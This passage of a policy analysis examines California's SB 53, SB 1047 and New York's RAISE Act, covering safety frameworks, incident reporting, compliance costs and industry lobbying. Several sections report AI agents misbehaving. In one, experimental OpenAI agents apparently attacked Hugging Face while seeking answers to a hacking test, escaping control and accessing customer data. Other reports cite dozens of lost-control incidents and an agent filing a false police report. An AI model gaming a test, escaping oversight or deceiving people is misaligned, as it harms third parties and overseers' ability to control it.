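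SB 1047's duties also started earlier than SB 53's. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, contrasts SB 1047's requirements before training with SB 53's focus on deployment. Some of SB 53's duties, including those on internal use, apply before release, but the law sets no conditions that a company must meet before it begins a training run.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act added

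SB 53's most important addition is that the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation of its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled customers.

However, the law sets few requirements for the framework's content. A company must describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics. One topic is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require a company to use any. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. New York's wording is slightly stronger, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

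The summaries of risk from internal use also go beyond common practice. A lab may use a model for months before announcing it, and in that time the model might help develop its successor or gain access to sensitive systems. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule. Both states require developers to summarize "any assessment", so a lab that assesses less has less to send, although its framework must still explain how it manages the risks of internal use.

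SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for safety, so an engineer who works on something else and notices a danger probably doesn't qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. SB 1047 would have protected every employee, and counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks as employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

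New York added registration, which has no equivalent in what labs did voluntarily. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Registration doesn't require state approval of any model, so it falls well short of the licensing that Altman proposed.

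### Anthropic's pause pledge

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2024 that legislation would make the labs' voluntary practices more permanent. Anthropic's commitment to pause was an early test of how far SB 53 does this. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on.

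SB 53 does not prevent a change like this. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require state approval or set a standard for the justification. Read literally, it would allow a company to drop a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the modified framework a few weeks later. The transparency report due at release would give outsiders some warning, since it must summarize the steps the company took under its framework.

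SB 53 may not have applied to Anthropic's pledge. In December 2025 the company published a separate compliance framework for the new law, and it continued to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary document, breaking it might not have counted as breaking the statutory framework. The attorney general could argue that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that a company cannot avoid the law by splitting its protocols between two documents. No court has ruled on this.

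SB 53 stops a company from ignoring a rule in its framework or changing the rule in secret. The company can still relax the rule because a competitor has pulled ahead, and if its framework has a clause like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, it may not even need to change the text. The sponsors' allies were right that the statute makes the publication of frameworks permanent, but companies can still drop the safety practices described in them. Under SB 1047, Anthropic could also have deleted its pledge, but it would still have had to take reasonable care and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

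### Compliance since January 2026

The official record is limited so far. According to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), the state's first anonymized summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders can read the frameworks and system cards but can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or how good the summaries of internal risk are.

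The first public accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

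OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked this ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

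The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. If the case went to court, the judge would have to interpret the company's internal policy much like a contract. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so the dispute depends mostly on what the framework meant. A lawyer might advise a lab to promise less for this reason, because a developer whose framework had no safeguard for high-risk cyber models could not have been accused of failing to apply one.

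Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said a company had only to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Critics of SB 53 on the left make a similar point, but Johnston was trying to get the law enforced.

The law did not cover a more serious event that summer. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the Hugging Face platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and the agents appear to have been looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets.

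California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The definition explains why. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
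- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Only the fourth category of reportable incident plausibly fit, and it requires both deception of the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, so the attack would not have been reportable there either, despite the state's 72-hour deadline. However, New York's new office can add reporting requirements by rule, which California's cannot.

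SB 1047 might have covered the attack. Under that bill, an incident would have been reportable, even if no one was hurt, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of a disaster large enough to count as critical harm. Wiener now says that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

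Companies disclosed more about these incidents than SB 53 required. OpenAI revealed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Labs that operate in Europe also face a broader rule, the European Union's AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act made the Hugging Face attack reportable, but doubts that it would cover every future incident.

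California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the title of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it is isolating its test environments more strictly and adding monitoring.

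The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to order changes, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. But the unfair competition law's fines are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. Four advocacy groups also relied on the unfair competition law that month when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites further incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. These cases suggest that the large labs' main legal exposure in California in 2026 came from general laws that apply to businesses of any size.

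Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how California should implement the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. It concludes that the state needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Public checking has barely begun. The field is also small. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

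### Whether codifying existing practice hurt rivals

A rule that costs the leading labs little to follow harms their rivals only if it also covers those rivals. Many critics showed that the leading labs could comply at little cost, but assumed without showing it that the rules would cover their rivals too.

SB 53 mostly meets the first condition but mostly fails the second. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, so it doesn't need a safety framework or risk assessments and doesn't have to send the state summaries of internal risk. The law exempts small competitors from the practices that the incumbents had already paid for.

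SB 1047, by contrast, covered well-funded labs with no revenue, but its audit, signed statement and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk were new to the incumbents as well. The critics' argument about fixed costs still applies to those labs. Salop and Scheffman's case of a standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing does not apply, because OpenAI and Google would also have had to hire auditors.

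The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it comes closest to meeting both conditions. It too covered well-funded labs with no revenue, and much of it required the kind of written safety plan that leading labs already had. But its bar on some model releases and its larger penalties could also hurt incumbents, and the chapter amendment later limited labs without large revenues to the lighter duties.

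The enacted laws can still favor some large companies over others. A rule that codifies the practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google requires more work from a large developer that never adopted them. In 2025 that was mainly xAI, which belonged to one of the world's richest men and was behind on documents more than on money. The advantage probably won't last, because the frameworks are public. A company that falls behind, or a startup that later passes $500 million in revenue, can use its competitors' versions as templates, so writing one is easier in 2026 than it was for Anthropic in 2023.

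Future amendments could change this. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, such as a breach of another company's security, and strengthen their own cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had already begun building such safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura said that large companies may be able to absorb such costs when their competitors can't.

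This is a better example of the bootlegger's strategy than anything in SB 53 itself, because the company asking for the rule has already paid much of the cost of meeting it. The effect would depend on which developers the new duties covered. If they covered every frontier developer, a new lab would need costly monitoring before it had a product to sell, but if they covered only large frontier developers, the cost would fall on competitors like Google, Meta and Anthropic.

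## What compliance costs and what other regulated industries show

A rule can reshape a market only if it costs enough to change what companies do. Published estimates for the AI bills and their closest equivalents run from tens of thousands of dollars a year per company to a few million. Most are guesses, because nobody had yet followed the rules when the estimates were made. California's official documents are little help, since the Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 listed costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules.

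### What the estimates cover

The nearest official figure comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have reported to the department every quarter, much as SB 53 makes large developers send California regular summaries of internal risk. The department estimated that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025) calculated in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this came to 333 hours per company. If only five companies had qualified, it would have been 1,000 hours each. Three industry groups told the department that its total was far too low.

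Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the Commerce rule's first year, ChatGPT's answer was 280, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. He asked the same kind of question about the RAISE Act in June 2025, the day before New York's Senate passed it. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), the answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that.

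Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and Rinehart stressed how widely these varied. But he opposed the bill, and even his highest estimate is less than a year and a half of one person's work. His earlier article gives hourly rates from $56.40, an official blend of clerical, compliance and legal wages, to $395 for an outside software engineer. At those rates, the first year of compliance would cost between $60,000 and $1.1 million. The version he priced also required outside audits, which the final act does not.

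The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) itemized its estimate. The group, which wanted stricter rules, priced the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations it counted:

- about €644,000 for internal testing, by five extra staff working for just over five months at San Francisco salaries;
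- about €410,000 for outside testing, a figure based on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries;
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management, based on the European Commission's own assessment.

The total is about €1.4 million, which the group presented as 0.07 percent of the investment in such a model. That investment is almost €2 billion because it includes buying the chips. Against the $100 million of computing that SB 1047 used as its threshold, the same total comes to about 1.5 percent, which is still small but 20 times the group's percentage.

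Other European percentages instead overstate compliance costs when people apply them to frontier models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the Commission expected its AI Act to add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, and that a study for the Commission put the increase as high as 17 percent. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, and most cost far less to build than a frontier model. Applied to a $100 million training run, those percentages would imply $6 million to $17 million, several times any estimate made by adding up the cost of each compliance task.

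Outside audits are probably the largest single compliance cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates for audits of different depths. A review that lasts a few weeks to a few months and relies mostly on the company's word might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that checks over several months whether the company followed its own procedures might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access might cost several million a year. SB 1047's yearly audit seems closest to the $1 million kind.

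The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits. According to the California Assembly, the draft allowed time for the young AI auditing industry to grow. CSIS found that legislators removed the requirement from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026, so large developers may have to pay for audits anyway.

Besides paying the fee, companies fear that an audit will expose trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more testing. The study trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's inner workings they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.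 But access was decisive in catching a developer that had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. A secretive company could therefore offer more testing in place of some access, but not in place of the access needed to catch cheating.

Delay could cost more than any of this. At a House hearing in September 2025, Kevin Frazier argued that conflicting state laws might force labs to change their training schedules, and that no lab could afford 50 different training runs (*Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He did not estimate the cost. His concern applies much more to SB 1047, whose duties began before training, than to the two enacted laws.

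### The same cost at different sizes

Another witness at that hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, said that costly and confusing compliance requirements were especially hard on "Little Tech" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is about the top of Rinehart's range plus a $1 million audit, so the figure is high for SB 53.

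| Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Duties under SB 53 if the company has trained a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 percent | Lighter |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4 percent | Heavier |
| $50 billion | 0.004 percent | Heavier |

With no exemption, the smallest company's share would be 2,500 times the largest company's. Thierer's point is arithmetically correct. However, a company with $20 million in revenue has duties under these bills only if it trains a frontier model, and *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. A company that spends $100 million on a run while earning $20 million depends on its investors' money, so it makes more sense to compare the $2 million with the cost of the run, of which it is 2 percent. That might deter investors who were already hesitating, but so might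 a small change in the price of chips.

SB 53's exemption removes most of even that cost. If the lighter duties took 100 hours at $395 an hour, the $20 million company would pay $39,500, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. Companies with no duties may still pay a lawyer to confirm that. The National Law Review advised businesses that develop or deploy frontier models to check whether the law applied to them, although it doesn't cover companies that only deploy someone else's model.

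The exemption also shifts the heaviest compliance cost, relative to revenue, to the company just above $500 million. It pays 100 times the share of revenue that the $50 billion company pays. If it keeps ten cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $20 million in additional revenue to recover the $2 million, so it would earn more profit at $499 million than at $510 million. A company growing 4 percent a year would take a year to get from $500 million to $520 million and might decide not to try, while one that doubles its sales every year would get there in about three weeks.

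### When a rule concentrates a market

The evidence critics of regulation can most fairly cite comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which authorities began enforcing on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, video hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

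One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones, so market concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall, but they persisted in advertising, the category regulators scrutinized most, where concentration was still 6.3 percent higher than before the law.

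Johnson and colleagues put most weight on the first weeks because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. They didn't observe prices. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and a strictly enforced law might have had a longer-lasting effect.

Under the GDPR, websites chose which vendors to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may favor large vendors for a better product or for lower legal risk. The GDPR makes a website answerable for sharing its visitors' data, so each site had a reason to avoid little-known vendors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no such duty on a lab's customers, so a startup risks nothing under either law by choosing a small lab's model over OpenAI's. Some corporate buyers may prefer a lab with a published safety framework, but a small lab can write one voluntarily.

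SB 1047 came somewhat closer to the GDPR pattern, since an operator of a large computing cluster might have preferred established customers to a new lab that it had to vet. But few startups would have rented enough computing power for this to affect them.

### When firms stay small to keep an exemption

The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, so it can't show the effect of exempting small firms, but French labor law can. When a French firm reaches 50 workers it must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and follow stricter rules for collective dismissals. Using tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturing firms, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that the number of firms drops sharply between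 49 workers and 50.

They explain the drop with a model in which a manager can stop at 49 workers or grow and accept the rules. A manager is indifferent between the two when

α·f(49) − 49w = α·f(n) − τwn − F

where α is the manager's ability, f(n) is what n workers produce, w is the wage, τ is the factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker, and F is a fixed cost. Managers a little less able than this one could run a larger firm but do better by stopping at 49.

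Garicano and colleagues estimate from the shape of the drop that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Small firms benefit most. If wages adjust freely, their profits rise by about 7 percent, because the rules reduce demand for labor and small firms pay the lower wages without having to comply. Large firms' profits fall by more than 1 percent. These results support the sponsors' claim that a size exemption helps small competitors. Given how rigid French wages are, the economy as a whole loses 3.4 percent of GDP, partly because some productive firms stay too small.

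The cost of the French rules rises with every worker hired, whereas a safety framework costs roughly the same for a company of any size. In the model, a fixed cost produces a cluster of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but doesn't shrink firms far beyond it. On this reasoning, SB 53 would not affect how much OpenAI sells, and any distortion would be among companies close to $500 million in annual revenue.

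American audit rules are a closer parallel, because much of their cost is fixed. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor vouch for the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared companies below that line with slightly larger ones that had to comply, measuring how the gap between the two groups changed from 1999–2001, before the act, to 2003–2005.

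After the act, the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter. The SEC measures a company's size at the end of that quarter. The closer a company was to $75 million, the stronger these tendencies were. The companies had reason to avoid the rule. *The effect of SOX section 404*, a *Journal of Finance* paper that used the same $75 million cutoff, found that compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

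GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, found in a sample of 96 companies that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then leveled off. The agency warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies. The increase is a noticeable expense for a company with $75 million in shares, but it is only about 0.2 percent of what a lab spends on a $100 million training run.

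The SEC has also had to decide how to treat companies with a lot of capital but few sales. In 2020 it exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the auditor's check, even if outsiders held up to $700 million of their shares. It was thinking of biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything. SB 53's revenue threshold does the same for a new AI lab that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue.

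Both studies suggest that firms hold back when they are near a threshold, can control the number it measures, and lose little by staying under it. Few AI labs near $500 million in revenue fit that description. Their investors reward growth, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so splitting the company wouldn't get it under the threshold. The compute threshold is easier to manage, because a developer can stop a training run at 95 percent of 10^26 operations and lose little. A large company from another industry has the strongest incentive to do this, because a single training run could take it from no duties to the full set. If it stayed under the threshold, the incumbents would have one fewer competitor at the frontier, but that competitor would be a large company, not a startup.

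### The market since January 2026

Only SB 53 is in force so far, and only for eleven months, so any evidence of market outcomes has to come from California. Critics predicted fewer new labs, less funding and companies leaving the state. All three can be counted, but counts for 2026 would be little evidence of the law's effects.

New frontier labs appear too rarely for anyone to tell quickly from their numbers whether a law deterred some of them. Suppose that without the law new labs would appear at random, averaging four a year, and that the law deterred one in four. The average would fall to three, but a year with three or fewer would happen 43 percent of the time even if the law had no effect. At those rates, the shortfall would take about 16 years to reach two standard deviations, the usual rough test for telling a real change from chance, and that assumes nothing else about the industry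 changed.

Funding rounds in 2026 also reflect investors' expectations for AI in general and other events that year. CSIS reports that after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability, the White House set up a voluntary system for early government access to new models. On 12 June, the federal government also issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Losing foreign customers can cost a lab far more than writing a safety framework. SpaceX's purchase of xAI also changed the field of competitors, for reasons unrelated to the $500 million threshold.

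Relocations would also be hard to interpret. Neither law depends on where a company has its head office, so a lab that moved to Texas but kept selling in California and New York would probably still have to comply, even if it gave the law as its reason for moving.

Companies' own explanations are the most direct evidence, but they come from interested parties. The clearest complaint about cost in 2026 came from OpenAI and concerned safeguards that SB 53 did not require, so it does not show what the law costs. A founder who gave up on a frontier lab because of the law would also be unlikely to announce it.

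Early results can mislead in either direction. The change the GDPR study found was largest after one week and had mostly vanished after seven months. Better records will come slowly, and New York's public list of large frontier developers will leave out the labs with little revenue, which critics expected the laws to discourage.

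## Which large companies supported and opposed each bill

The companies the bills covered were best placed to predict how the bills would affect competition. They knew their own costs, had lawyers reading each draft, and stood to profit from any law that held back smaller rivals. Their positions therefore show how they expected the bills to affect them, which cost estimates can't show.

A company's position can help pass or kill a bill before the vote, but after the governor signs, it mostly affects the company's reputation and its relations with the officials who will enforce the law.

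| Company or group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed (21 August 2024) | Before passage: wanted other commitments to count as compliance (August 2025). After signing: welcomed it | Before signing: lobbied against it, by one report. At signing: supported it (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | Too early (June 2024); support if amended (23 July); benefits likely outweigh costs (21 August) | Before passage: endorsed it (September 2025) | Before signing: had reservations (June 2025). At signing: supported it |
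| Google | Opposed (by August 2024) | Before passage: none registered | Before signing: lobbied against it, by one report |
| Meta | Opposed (June 2024) | Before passage: none registered. After signing: called it a positive step | Before signing: lobbied against it, by one report |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers as a critic (by August 2024) | Before passage: none registered | None known |
| Amazon | None known in its own name | Before passage: none registered | None known |
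| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, in favor (26 August 2024) | Before passage: none registered | None known |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed (June 2024) | After signing: criticized it | Before signing: a partner attacked it (June 2025) |
| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet | Opposed; asked for a veto (6 September 2024) | Before passage: opposed unless amended (September 2025) | No joint position |

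"None registered" means that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the company as neither a supporter nor an opponent on 11 September 2025, two days before SB 53's final vote. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the previous week's amendments.

### SB 1047

In a five-page letter to Wiener about SB 1047, Meta's Rob Sherman complained of a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also thought the bill asked too much of model developers, who might have to answer for what other people did with their technology, as GovTech explained. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported Google's prediction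 that California would become one of the least favorable places in the world to develop AI. It also listed Microsoft among the opponents and reported that the company had written to lawmakers at length.

OpenAI did not come out against SB 1047 until 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, mainly argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand those risks, and that companies might leave California. He had no objection to state laws on deepfakes, bias in hiring, and infrastructure such as data centers.

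Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for national security risks but did not mention the expensive parts of the bill, which were the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement and the bar on releasing dangerous models. Either OpenAI cared less about the cost than about who was in charge, or it thought that complaining about safety audits would look bad. Kwon also did not argue that the bill would help companies like his own, which many startups gave as their main objection.

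Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed during the summer. In June, Amodei said on a podcast that this sort of regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. Goldman suggested that Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution, might fear limits on its own models. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its requests included dropping the planned Frontier Model Division. On the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

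In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Kohler (2024) called Anthropic's position "measured support". Anthropic said it took this position because its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years, and because it doubted that Congress or the market would deal with the problem in time. Observers suspected Anthropic of self-interest in 2024 for holding back from a safety bill, and Sacks had the same suspicion in 2025 when the company backed one.

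Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, wrote on X on 26 August 2024 that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass SB 1047. He said he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years. His support is hard to explain as an attempt to impose xAI's existing practices on competitors, because xAI had no safety framework at the time and would have had to do more than OpenAI or Google to comply.

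Trade groups made most of the case that the bill would hurt small companies. The Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players" because it was more lenient toward models built on those companies' models than toward new ones. The group's corporate backers have included Amazon, Google and Meta, so companies that would supposedly profit from entrenchment were helping to pay for the campaign against the bill. This makes it unlikely that they secretly hoped the bill would pass. It does not make the argument wrong, and the Assembly's privacy committee later found some merit in it.

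On 6 September, after the legislature had passed SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom to veto it. They compared a model developer to an engine designer required to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine. They also said the bill would harm far more than "Big Tech", including startups that build on the newest models. The signatories included the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and the National Venture Capital Association, whose members invest in startups.

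The groups also said in the letter that they would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards. This is a reason not to read their veto request as a rejection of all state regulation, though the promise was easy to make.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) had already written separately in August, pointing out that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020. Many companies could therefore have been harmed if the bill damaged the whole ecosystem, but it would have covered few of them directly, since almost none could have paid for a $100 million training run. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, and a second coalition asked for a veto. Its members, listed in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, included NetChoice, which represents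 large internet companies, and Engine, which lobbies for startups.

The open-source groups did not all agree with Meta. In a letter to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) expressed concern about the bill "as currently written" and asked for changes to protect the open-source community, but did not oppose it. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, was more critical, warning that startups would lose access to advanced models and come to depend on proprietary ones. Mozilla and EleutherAI had no large commercial models to protect, so their milder letter is probably the better guide to how serious the problem was. On that evidence, the bill had a real defect that further amendments might have fixed.

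### SB 53

Anthropic was the only large lab to register a position on SB 53. In its letter of support, which the committee reprinted, the company warned that without the bill, competition could tempt labs to cut back on safety work and publish less about it. It also said the law would create a level playing field.

A level playing field was the most likely commercial benefit to Anthropic. It would have applied only among large frontier developers, since the heavier duties fell only on them. If Anthropic meant to keep publishing risk assessments anyway, a law requiring OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to do the same would stop them from saving money or time by publishing less. Anthropic would mostly have been restraining companies bigger than itself.

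Several small AI companies also supported SB 53, among them Elicit, which makes a research assistant, and Scorecard, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Support from so few firms is weak evidence of what most startups thought, but it weakens the claim that startups as a class saw the bill as a threat.

The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, took the position "oppose unless amended" and listed what they wanted:

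- obligations that did not extend to models other companies had substantially modified;
- more protection for trade secrets, and less frequent summaries of internal risk;
- no special whistleblower rules for one industry;
- smaller penalties for paperwork errors, and at least 60 days to correct a violation;
- a law based on a model's risk and not on its developer's size.

In their last request, the groups wrote that small developers can build models as risky as those of large ones, gave DeepSeek as their example, and objected that the bill left such developers out. They were asking California to extend the heavier rules to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If legislators had agreed, SB 53 would have been much closer to the law Sacks described, which burdens small labs more than large ones.

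There are more innocent explanations for the trade groups' objection that SB 53 spared small companies. The expert report that Newsom commissioned had made the same point about company size, and the groups quoted it. They had also complained in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored the dangers of cheaper models. A trade group that dislikes a bill may also ask for a broader scope because a broader bill draws more opponents. Still, the California Chamber of Commerce argued against SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that it would devastate small companies, and a year later it argued against SB 53 on the grounds that it spared them.

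OpenAI did not register, but in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI published the letter the month before SB 53 passed, although The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* dates the request to after the bill became law. The proposal would have spared companies duplicate work. It would also have helped some incumbents more than others, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed the European code and Meta had refused.

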